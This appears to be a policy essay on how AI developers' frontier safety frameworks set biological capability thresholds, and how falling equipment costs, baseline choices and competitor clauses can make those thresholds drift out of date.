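# Setting dangerous capability thresholds when the cost of causing harm keeps falling

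## What capability thresholds are and why falling costs matter to them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers further assessment or stronger safeguards when an AI model reaches it. AI developers publish these thresholds in their frontier safety policies. Many concern biology. For example, a developer might decide in advance to strengthen its safeguards once a model can significantly help people with little scientific training make a biological weapon.

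Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it catalogued. The policies were voluntary at first, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that new laws, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, increasingly require them.

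### How a frontier safety policy works

Under a capability threshold, a developer must take certain precautions if a model can do a certain thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described the usual structure in its June 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. A developer first tests whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further. This arrangement is attractive because the developer doesn't have to put heavy safeguards in place years before any model needs them, or invent a response on the day a dangerous ability appears.

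Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets out safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards are filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls that exempt trusted users from those filters, and security measures for the company's systems.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is difficult. Developers combine question sets, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and trials with human participants, and no single test is likely to settle the matter. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how uncertain these judgements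 are. In practice, a threshold covers a fairly wide range of capability, even when it is written as a single line. Anyone who argues that a threshold has drifted therefore has to show that the drift is large enough to matter given the width of that range.

### Four kinds of threshold

Developers could have drawn their lines in some other quantity than ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from May of that year, distinguishes four options:

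- A capability threshold names an ability that matters to some threat and that may pose an unacceptable risk if nobody mitigates it. Testers can check for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the ability is only an indirect sign of the harm that might follow.
- A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. It addresses the harm directly, and it is the hardest of the four to apply, because someone has to produce the probability.
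- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. Developers can measure it easily, and they know it before they test anything. It is a poor guide to danger, though, since more computing power doesn't always mean more risk.
- An outcome-based threshold starts from a threat scenario, such as a non-expert using AI to create a biological weapon, and the developer assesses how much the model would contribute to it. This ties the test to real harm, provided that someone can write scenarios that are both realistic and reasonably complete.

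Most developers chose capability thresholds for biology, mainly for practical reasons. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have failure data and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) draws this comparison and points out that frontier AI has no such history, may fail in unprecedented ways, and acts through social conditions that are difficult to model. Raman and colleagues add that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to have a very broad plausible range, which is of little use for setting a clear threshold. Compute thresholds fail because better algorithms let developers build a risky system with less computing power, so a fixed figure can miss small dangerous models while burdening evaluators with large harmless ones. Capability is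 more closely related to harm than computing power is, and it is easier to measure than harm itself.

A drawback of this compromise is that the developer makes a judgement about risk without stating it as a number. By drawing a line at some level of ability, it judges that a model below the line is tolerable without the extra safeguards. Raman and colleagues similarly observe that capability thresholds can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. That judgement also depends on conditions in the world when the developer made it.

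### Uplift, baseline, marginal risk and absolute risk

Most biological thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Organisations use the word inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a paper from the research institute RAND, where uplift covers any gain in human performance from access to AI, with the UK AI Safety Institute's focus on how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI has sometimes used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

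A harmless experiment makes the idea concrete. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work to each carry out a common exercise, getting laboratory bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five participants had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's model o1. On the first attempt, one of the five with only the internet finished the whole exercise, compared with three of the five who also had the model. Ten people are far too few for statistical significance, so the figures are useful here only as an illustration.

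The baseline is the state of the world that the researchers compare against, in this case a novice with the internet and a success rate of 20%. With the model the rate is 60%, so the uplift is 40 percentage points. Now suppose that the exercise were something harmful. Absolute risk is the total level of risk, whatever its source, and it would correspond to the full 60%. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, and it would correspond to the 40 points. (A real risk estimate would also need the number of people who try and the damage each success does. The success rate stands in for all of that here.)

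Marginal risk needs to be measured as a difference, not a ratio. Koessler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 20% to 60% adds much more risk than one that raises it from 0.2% to 0.6%, though both triple it.

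Developers like marginal risk partly because it is easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody has a good estimate of the absolute risk. Comparing two groups is at least feasible, though the results are noisy. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial, with 153 novices working for eight weeks. In a cell culture task, 68.8% of those with AI models succeeded, against 55.3% of those with only the internet, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for significance (P = 0.059). The researchers found no significant difference across the whole workflow. Because the models date from mid-2025, the trial is weak evidence about what current models can do, but it is better evidence that uplift is hard to measure.

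The baseline is also less clear than it seems. Search engines now include AI, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns that a control group with "internet only" may get AI help anyway. Hong and colleagues had to block AI models on the participants' devices and on the network to create a group without AI access. Some developers compare their models with the resources available in a fixed past year and others with whatever is available now, and it is disputed which comparison is right.

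### Why a fixed level of help can mean a different level of risk

Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier starts selling a cheap kit that removes the most fiddly steps in the bacteria exercise. Three of five novices now succeed with the internet alone, and four of five succeed with the same model as before. The model's uplift has fallen from 40 percentage points to 20, while the share of assisted novices who succeed has risen from 60% to 80%. Measuring only uplift would therefore show an improvement, even though the situation has got worse in terms of what people can now do.

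Harm depends on the model's help and on everything else an attacker can buy or learn. Let $p(h, e)$ be the chance that some attacker succeeds, where $h$ is the help the model gives and $e$ is the rest of the world: prices, equipment, commercial services, published know-how and defences. A developer that writes a capability threshold in effect picks a level of help $h^*$ at which $p(h^*, e_0)$ is the highest risk it will tolerate, given the world $e_0$ at the time of writing. (Developers don't calculate this, and attackers differ widely, but this is roughly the judgement they make.) If attacks have become easier some years later, in world $e_1$, then $p(h^*, e_1)$ is greater than $p(h^*, e_0)$, and a model slightly below the threshold can pass every test while carrying more risk than the developer meant to accept. To hold the risk constant, the developer would have to lower $h^*$.

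A threshold can also become stricter than intended. If more DNA suppliers screen their orders, for instance, an attacker may need more help than when the threshold was set. The right threshold depends on attack difficulty, meaning the money, time, skill, equipment and luck an attacker needs to succeed against existing defences.

The industry knows about the problem. In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum objects to permanently fixed standards partly because threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most mature safety-critical industries check their systems against acceptance criteria within a stable baseline, which AI developers don't have. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that companies frequently word their thresholds without making clear whether they are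 assessing the model's raw ability or that ability combined with its surroundings. A change in $e$ should enter the assessment only if the surroundings are included, and then somebody has to keep measuring it.

Separating the model's help from the rest of the world is also a simplification. In the invented example, the kit replaced some of the model's help, so uplift shrank, but other technologies could make the model more useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes risks that arise when AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating other software, work with specialised biological tools and with automated laboratories that customers can use remotely. A novice gains more from a cheap automated laboratory if they have a model that can run it. A fall in the price of laboratory automation could therefore raise or lower measured uplift,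 and the absolute risk could rise in either case.

Attempts to quantify risk run into the same difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts first estimate each step of a harmful scenario without language models, relying heavily on how often similar events have happened, and then estimate what the models add. If an expensive step used to deter most attackers but has since become cheap, the historical frequency will probably understate the risk even without language models.

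Prices are a natural way to measure this drift because buyers and sellers record them, whereas nobody tracks attackers' skill or luck from year to year. The relevant prices are those of DNA sequencing (reading DNA), DNA synthesis (making it to order) and laboratory automation. But cheaper inputs make an attack easier only to the extent that money was the obstacle. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology, and if they are right, halving the price of an input may barely change a novice's chance of success.

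The experience curve, or Wright's law, is a well-known tool for forecasting falling prices. It describes a pattern in which unit cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles. If the inputs to biological work follow a similar pattern, a developer might be able to estimate in advance how long a capability threshold will remain useful, or write one that adjusts as the difficulty of an attack changes.

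## What today's thresholds hold fixed

Falling prices can make a capability threshold outdated only if the threshold depends on something prices affect, such as what an attacker can afford. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described an "emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold", and the published thresholds resemble one another. Most developers worry about a person with modest training who uses a model to make a known kind of weapon. But they make quite different assumptions about how much money that person has and what they could have done without the model.

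Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and Microsoft's in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Microsoft describes the ability it tracks in general terms, then divides it into four levels, from low to critical, in an appendix.

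*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turns the requirements of several companies' policies, including Amazon's, into definitions precise enough for a trial. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, but Amazon's policy doesn't contain these definitions.

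A dash in the table means that the wording summarised in that row leaves the point open.

| Threshold | Attacker's skill | Budget | Time allowed | Compared with | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical background, e.g. a science degree | – | – | – | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Recent PhDs from top programmes | Millions of dollars | – | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
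| Anthropic, known weapons, 2025 version (since replaced) | Basic science background, no specialised expertise | "Funding", no amount | Up to one year | Online resources of 2023 | – |
| OpenAI, High | Basic relevant technical background | – | – | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | – | – | – | Could cause millions of deaths |
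| Google, uplift level 1 | – | "Low to medium resourced" | – | A world without generative AI, no year | "Severe", no figure |
| Meta, outcome 1 | Low or moderate | – | – | Existing tools without general-purpose AI, no year | Known medium-impact weapons |
| Meta, outcome 2 | High | "Well-resourced" | – | As for outcome 1 | Weapons equivalent to known high-impact agents |
| Meta, outcome 3 | High | "Extensive resources" | – | As for outcome 1 | High-impact weapons with novel capabilities |
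| Microsoft, general description | – | – | – | Tools available now, including AI models | Threat to national security or large-scale public safety |
| Gupta and colleagues, trial definitions for biology | Some college biology, no biology degree | – | – | Public tools such as search engines, no year | At least 100 casualties |

### The attacker's skill, money and time

Developers describe skill in more detail than money or time, but they don't agree on who counts as a novice. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic technical background. Gupta and colleagues required participants in the biology part of their trial to have completed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but they excluded biology graduates, who have only a basic background under Anthropic's policy.

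Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the only one in the table that gives even a rough budget. It concerns models that could stand in for the scarce experts who are currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work, from design through deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, a potential catastrophe at least comparable to COVID-19, and a comparison world with only the best AI models of 2023. The budget and the year are examples, not strict limits, and "millions of dollars" could mean two million or nine.

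Google and Meta use relative terms instead, such as "low to medium resourced" and "well-resourced". Several of Meta's cyberattack scenarios involve attacks carried out for much less money or time than would be feasible without frontier AI, but its biological and chemical scenarios contain no such comparison.

Anthropic used to be more specific about known weapons. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it compared what attackers could achieve with full access to a model with what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources". It assumed the attackers had funding, up to a year, and no specialised expertise at the start. Version 3.4 gives no comparison year, budget or time limit for known weapons, but it adds the condition that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

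Whoever designs a trial of a new model still has to decide the imagined attacker's budget and time limit, even though the policy no longer gives these details. Outsiders could read part of that decision in version 2.2 of the policy, but under version 3.4 they have to look for it in the reports on particular models. Two assessments a few years apart could rest on different assumptions without any change to the policy.

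### What the attacker could have done without the model

Thresholds with similar comparison years in the table hold different things fixed. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help beyond "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", which seems to cover tools of every kind. Anthropic's 2023 footnote concerns only AI models. Read literally, the team without the new model has the AI of 2023 but today's equipment, prices and scientific papers. Google also removes only generative AI from the comparison, and mentions no year. Microsoft removes nothing and considers how much a model adds to the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

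The choice affects how a fall in costs shows up in the results. Take the invented kit that made the bacteria exercise easier. Before the kit, 20% of novices succeeded alone and 60% succeeded with the model. Afterwards the figures were 60% and 80%. There are at least three ways to calculate the model's uplift once the kit is on sale:

- A tester can remove only the AI from today's world. The uplift is then 20 percentage points (80 minus 60).
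- A tester can compare today's assisted novice with an unassisted novice from before the kit. The uplift is 60 points (80 minus 20), and the model gets the credit for the kit.
- A tester can put both novices in the earlier world. The uplift is 40 points (60 minus 20), and the kit has no effect on the result at all.

Google's wording fits the first calculation best. OpenAI's wording limits the person without the model to the tools of 2021 but leaves unclear whether the same limit applies to the person with the model. It is therefore consistent with both the second and the third calculation, which differ by 20 points in this example.

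In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert teacher's in several CBRN domains. But the model improved on public tools by a significant margin only in the radiological domain. A developer that looked only at the quality of the model's instructions would therefore have reached a more worrying conclusion than one that looked at uplift over public tools.

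A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, now repeats the 2021 comparison. It explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says that this document and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, and that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that goes beyond the law. For example, OpenAI relied on the Preparedness Framework when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities for cyberattacks.

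The newer framework sorts models into three tiers. For biology and chemistry, tier 2 has the same wording as the High threshold and tier 3 the same wording as Critical. Tier 1 covers models that offer little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", without specifying a year. Because search engines now include AI, a new model could fit tier 1 by adding little to what anyone can find today, and also fit tier 2 by adding a great deal to the tools of 2021. This overlap will probably grow as public tools improve.

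### OpenAI's "net new" test

The Preparedness Framework mentions the cost of an attack only in a test that OpenAI applies before it sets any threshold. OpenAI closely tracks a type of capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is net new if existing tools, without frontier AI, don't currently make the outcome possible at the same scale, for the same attacker, or "for that cost".

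Including cost widens the test considerably. Suppose a government laboratory could already bring about some outcome for a very large sum. The outcome would still count as net new if AI let a small group achieve it, or let the same laboratory achieve it for a tenth of the money.

Ordinary price falls could also change whether OpenAI tracks a capability. Suppose that an attack costs ten times what a small group can afford, and that AI would close this gap. If cheaper equipment closes it first, the group no longer needs AI, and the outcome is no longer new. On a strict reading, OpenAI would then stop tracking the capability just as the attack came within reach. OpenAI's example of existing tools, those "available as of 2021", prevents this because equipment that became cheap later needn't count. The wording is a bit awkward, though, because "currently" and "existing" refer to the present, while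 the example refers to 2021.

Meta applies almost the same test, and OpenAI says its conditions are partly based on an earlier version of Meta's framework. Meta's current test doesn't specify a year, and Meta says it may remove an outcome from the framework if the outcome no longer meets the conditions. On paper, then, a large enough fall in costs could remove a catastrophic outcome from the framework, though Meta seems unlikely to apply the test so mechanically. One could defend the rule by arguing that AI developers aren't mainly responsible for risks that exist without AI, but this defence is weak if the model would still make the attack more likely to succeed.

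### Three ways of going out of date

A threshold can become outdated because the budget it describes buys more over time, because the year it uses for comparison gets further in the past, or because the tests behind it no longer distinguish between models.

Anthropic's "millions of dollars" clause is the one that depends most directly on prices. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project costs $4 million when the policy takes effect, and that everything it needs becomes 20% cheaper each year. Three years later the project costs about $2 million, so groups poorer than the team Anthropic had in mind can afford it. If half of the original cost was wages that stayed the same, the project costs about $3 million. Both figures are still in the millions, so the clause still applies after three years of quite fast decline. After ten years the two figures would be about $430,000 and $2.2 million.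 Whether the clause is out of date by then depends mostly on how much of the budget goes on things that don't get cheaper.

The relative terms that Google and Meta use have a similar problem that is harder to see. They give no sum of money that could become outdated, but an assessor who imagines a "low to medium resourced" attacker must have some level of resources in mind, and has to update what those resources can buy. Falling costs affect the skill clauses indirectly. A person with a biology degree will have the same degree in ten years, but may be able to buy kits and services that make up for some of the skill they lack.

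A developer's testing method affects how much of this drift it notices. If testers let the imagined team shop at today's prices, the team can buy more and needs a less capable model to cross the threshold, so the threshold tightens automatically to some extent. Falling prices don't affect the score on a fixed set of exam questions. Fixed questions are more dangerous because developers are reassured by a low score. Google, for instance, considers a model acceptable to deploy if it reaches none of the company's capability levels. Its reasoning, which gets weaker as attacks get easier, is that such a model shouldn't have the capabilities to contribute substantially to serious harm.

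A few clauses take the equipment into account. One of the two parts of OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Better automated laboratories could make an unchanged model meet that threshold. Google defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Cheaper equipment could shrink that set, but Google would have to redo its analysis for this to have any effect. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

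A comparison with a past year, such as 2021, has a fixed baseline, but testers find it harder to recreate as time passes. Hong and colleagues had to block AI models even for a comparison with the present-day internet. Recreating the search results, commercial services and prices of 2021 would be much harder. Even in 2025, Anthropic conceded in a footnote that its comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice, and that it gave the year mainly to clarify what the threshold meant.

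An outdated budget tends to make the threshold too lax, because poorer attackers can now afford the same project. An outdated comparison year tends to make it too strict if only the assisted person gets today's tools, because everything that has become easier since that year counts as help from the model. A policy that fixes both could therefore be wrong in both directions at once, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

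Thresholds that don't name a baseline year avoid this problem because their baseline changes as the world does. Microsoft's changes fastest because it includes the AI models that other developers have released. Google's and Meta's baselines exclude certain kinds of AI, so they change only when something else does.

Tests stop being useful mostly because models improve, and laboratory prices have little to do with it. If every new model scores close to full marks on a test, the test can't show which of them is more dangerous. Microsoft's first round of screening uses benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. To avoid this problem, it admits a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70%. Once a benchmark is saturated, nearly every advanced model would go on to closer assessment, and the screening would save little effort.

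Saturation is more of a problem in the closer assessment itself. OpenAI explains in its newer framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. Once models do well on such a test, it no longer rules anything out. OpenAI has in the past responded by treating models as though they had crossed a threshold when it couldn't show otherwise. Anthropic has largely stopped specifying its tests in advance, explaining in its policy's change log that its most accurate tests change often and that specific methods may become outdated as research advances.

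This affects every clause about the amount of help a model gives: "significantly help" at Anthropic, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" at OpenAI, "uplift" at Google and Microsoft, and "substantially contribute" at Meta. All of these need a test that can distinguish a little help from a lot. Google's partial remedy is to set "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels and move them if the rate of progress suggests the margin is too small. The margin allows for progress in AI between assessments, but Google doesn't mention laboratory costs in connection with it. If the tests stop being able to distinguish a little help from a lot before prices have changed much, a good forecast of prices won't keep a threshold useful for much longer.

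Drift also matters less for a threshold that a developer's best models have already reached. Anthropic has its stronger protections against known weapons in place and says it will maintain or improve them. A small change in where the threshold should be makes no practical difference for models that have these protections. It could matter for a smaller model just below the threshold, and for the higher threshold for novel weapons.

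### What prices leave unchanged

The severity clause is the least affected by prices, because a thousand deaths are the same harm whatever DNA synthesis costs. Inflation erodes limits stated in dollars, but slowly. At 3% a year, a billion dollars loses about a quarter of its value in ten years.

The published figures differ by much more than that. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's newer framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would fall well short of severe harm under the older framework, but it would count under the newer one and would meet the minimum of 100 casualties in Gupta and colleagues' trial. Google gives no figure for "severe", or for the lower level it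 recently added for attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm".

Risk can rise even when a threshold fixes the severity of harm, because an attack that would kill thousands of people can become more likely. None of the thresholds in the table includes a probability. Google's comes closest because it refers to "additional expected harm", which depends on likelihood as well as severity. If attacks became easier and Google updated its scenarios to match, the expected harm from the same model could rise without any change to the threshold's wording.

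Meta argues that a framework built on outcomes will last longer than one built on capabilities, because the catastrophes that developers want to prevent change less than the models do. The outcomes do change less, but to judge a particular model, Meta still has to write threat scenarios and list the capabilities that would enable them. For its first outcome, the example capabilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and an ability to summarise technical material for non-experts. If equipment takes over some of the work that used to require such knowledge, a less knowledgeable model could contribute just as much to the outcome. Meta would then need to revise the list, even though the outcome hadn't changed.

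Some developers have left room for revisions of this kind. When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk from a model under its newer framework, it records its reasons and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. A fall in the price of a laboratory service could be one of those conditions, though OpenAI doesn't give it as an example. OpenAI also lists market analyses among the sources for its risk assessments.

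## Which baseline added risk is measured against

As the tools around a model get cheaper and better, the baseline determines whether the threshold should become stricter or looser. A developer that wants to keep total risk constant needs a stricter threshold, because attackers need less help from the model to succeed. A developer that counts only the risk the model adds to today's world would set a looser one, because attackers could already do more without the model.

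Invented scores for a harmless task show how this happens. Suppose amateurs repair old radios and an expert marks each repair out of 100. With the tools of 2021, the average score is 30. Today, with cheaper testing equipment and the AI models already on sale, it is 60. Adding a new model raises it to 70. The new model's uplift is 40 points against the 2021 baseline and 10 points against today's. A developer that strengthens its safeguards at an uplift of 25 points would do so with the 2021 baseline but not with today's.

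One possible rule is a cap on the total, under which nobody may release a model that takes the average score above 75. Another is a limit on additions, under which each model may add up to 15 points to whatever amateurs can score without it. The table includes a later year in which amateurs score 70 with other tools alone.

| | 2021 | Today | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the new model | 30 | 60 | 70 |
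| Most a model may add under the cap of 75 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| Highest total possible under the limit of 15 on additions | 45 | 75 | 85 |

The two rules happen to give the same result today, but in the later year, a model that adds 10 points exceeds the cap while staying within the limit on additions.

Measuring uplift against a fixed year works much like capping the total score, as long as the person with the model may use today's tools. If the 2021 score is 30, limiting uplift to 45 points limits the total to 75. OpenAI words its comparison with the tools of 2021 as a test of uplift, but it effectively limits absolute risk if testers allow today's tools.

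### The case for measuring what a model adds

The practical argument for measuring added risk applies well beyond frontier AI. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody knows how well the existing process works, because its outcomes take years to appear or cost too much to check, and people assume that a long-standing process is safe. Comparing the AI system with the existing process is more practical than working out the true risk of either.

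If an AI system replaces an existing process, the risk from the old process disappears, so a system that is no riskier shouldn't raise the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a European transport rule of this kind, under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This reasoning only partly applies to frontier models, because a new model is usually added to the models and tools people already have. Its risk adds to theirs, so a series of models that each add a little risk can raise the total a lot.

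I think the better argument is about control.

A developer can change its own model and safeguards, but not the price of testing equipment or DNA synthesis. Suppose other tools alone now bring the total for amateurs to 76. Every new model then exceeds a cap of 75, even one that adds nothing, and withholding that model would leave the total at 76. The cap is then a poor guide to whether a developer should release a particular model. The total still matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to regulate equipment or prepare for attacks.

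Koessler and colleagues take a similar position in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They usually prefer limits on added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one. But they find it unclear what the baseline should include. It could leave out existing AI systems, include only those of the company's competitors, or include the company's own as well. A company might even count the models it expects competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

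### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, name the two main options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' frontier safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. This matters because the measured added risk depends on the baseline. In the radio example, the new model adds 10 points on a post-AI baseline and 40 on a pre-AI baseline set in 2021.

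A pre-AI baseline can still include today's equipment, as Google's wording suggests. Added risk measured against that baseline doesn't reflect a fall in equipment costs. A developer that wants its threshold to account for falling costs would need to specify a baseline year for everything, including equipment.

Alaga and Chen worry mainly about a shift towards post-AI baselines. Each model could then look safe because it adds little risk, while the cumulative risk became unacceptable. Suppose three companies release models one after another, and each raises the average score by 10 points, from 60 to 70, then 80, then 90. Each company compares its model with the one before, so every release stays within the limit of 15 points, but the average score passes 75 with the second release. Measured against 2021, the uplifts are 40, 50 and 60 points, so a developer with a fixed baseline would see the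 rise.

Equal increases in a score can also correspond to unequal increases in risk. Suppose that a complete repair takes ten independent steps, and that the score is the percentage chance of getting each step right. The chance of getting all ten right is about 0.6% at a score of 60, 2.8% at 70, 10.7% at 80 and 34.9% at 90. The first model, which raises the score from 60 to 70, therefore adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of a complete repair, while the third, which raises it from 80 to 90, adds about 24. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. But a developer that tests single steps against a moving baseline could easily give both models the same rating.

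How much a new release should raise the baseline depends on its safeguards. If they reliably stop attackers from getting dangerous help, the model adds little to what attackers can do, and other developers shouldn't count its full abilities in the baseline. The accumulation that Alaga and Chen describe is therefore worst when models are easy to misuse. Cheaper equipment has no such safeguards, and a post-AI baseline includes it just as it includes other companies' models.

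Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Developers could state their baseline with almost no effort, but reducing aggregate risk is much harder because no single company controls it.

### A fixed year or today's tools

The Frontier Model Forum discussed the choice twice in 2025 and left it open both times. In its May brief, it argued that measuring against a fixed year can prevent a "shifting goalpost". If developers always compare a new model with the latest tools, the model's relative effect can stay flat or shrink as those tools improve. This can mask a dangerous rise in absolute capabilities, possibly one that calls for a response from society. But the Forum added that a fixed year may be too inflexible to last, because background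 risk changes too. Its members were divided at the time, with Anthropic and OpenAI using a fixed year and Amazon and Meta using current tools.

With the radio scores, an inflexible baseline could make it impossible to tell a powerful model from a useless one. Once amateurs score above 75 with other tools alone, every new model has an uplift of more than 45 points over 2021. The test would still be a useful warning that amateurs can do much more than they could in 2021, but developers would need another measure to decide which models should get the strongest safeguards.

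The Frontier Model Forum considered fixing the tolerated level of risk at a date such as 2023 in a June 2025 report from its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* series. This would give developers a clear and consistent benchmark, but it could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors used weaker safeguards, and companies might be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. Measuring added risk instead lets developers respond as conditions change, but it permits what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up though none crosses a threshold. An irresponsible company can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

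The concern about competition is a reason to doubt that companies would keep to a fixed standard, not that the standard measures risk well, whereas risk creep is a fault in the measurement itself. The Forum's other objection to fixed standards, that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, applies mainly to a fixed level of ability. A developer could keep the tolerated risk fixed, update its estimate of how easy attacks have become, and use both to set a new capability limit.

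The Forum suggested that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make this workable. This would stop a company from falling behind the others on safety, but it would do little about a rise in risk that affects every company equally, such as one caused by cheaper laboratory equipment.

### When a competitor's model changes the baseline

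Cheaper equipment takes years to change what attackers can do, but a competitor can change it in a day by releasing a capable model with weak safeguards. Several companies have written clauses for this case, which mostly concern what happens after a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI, for example, compares its models with the tools of 2021 when deciding whether they have reached the High threshold for biology, but it may consider a competitor's conduct when deciding how strong its safeguards need to be. The level of protection can therefore change even when the threshold's baseline is fixed.

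Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, analysed these clauses in October 2025. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by then, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The evidence is stronger for some of these companies than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI said outright that they might lower or adjust their safeguards. Google's September 2025 version allowed for weaker security if a model was no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon only compared their models with existing tools. Microsoft included open-weight models among those tools, and Amazon might have included other companies' models.

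Under Meta's wording at the time, a model met the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model. If two companies had models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would be critical under a literal reading, because the attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

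OpenAI attached the most conditions to its clause. According to its April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under the last condition, OpenAI could lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful developer, but not below them.

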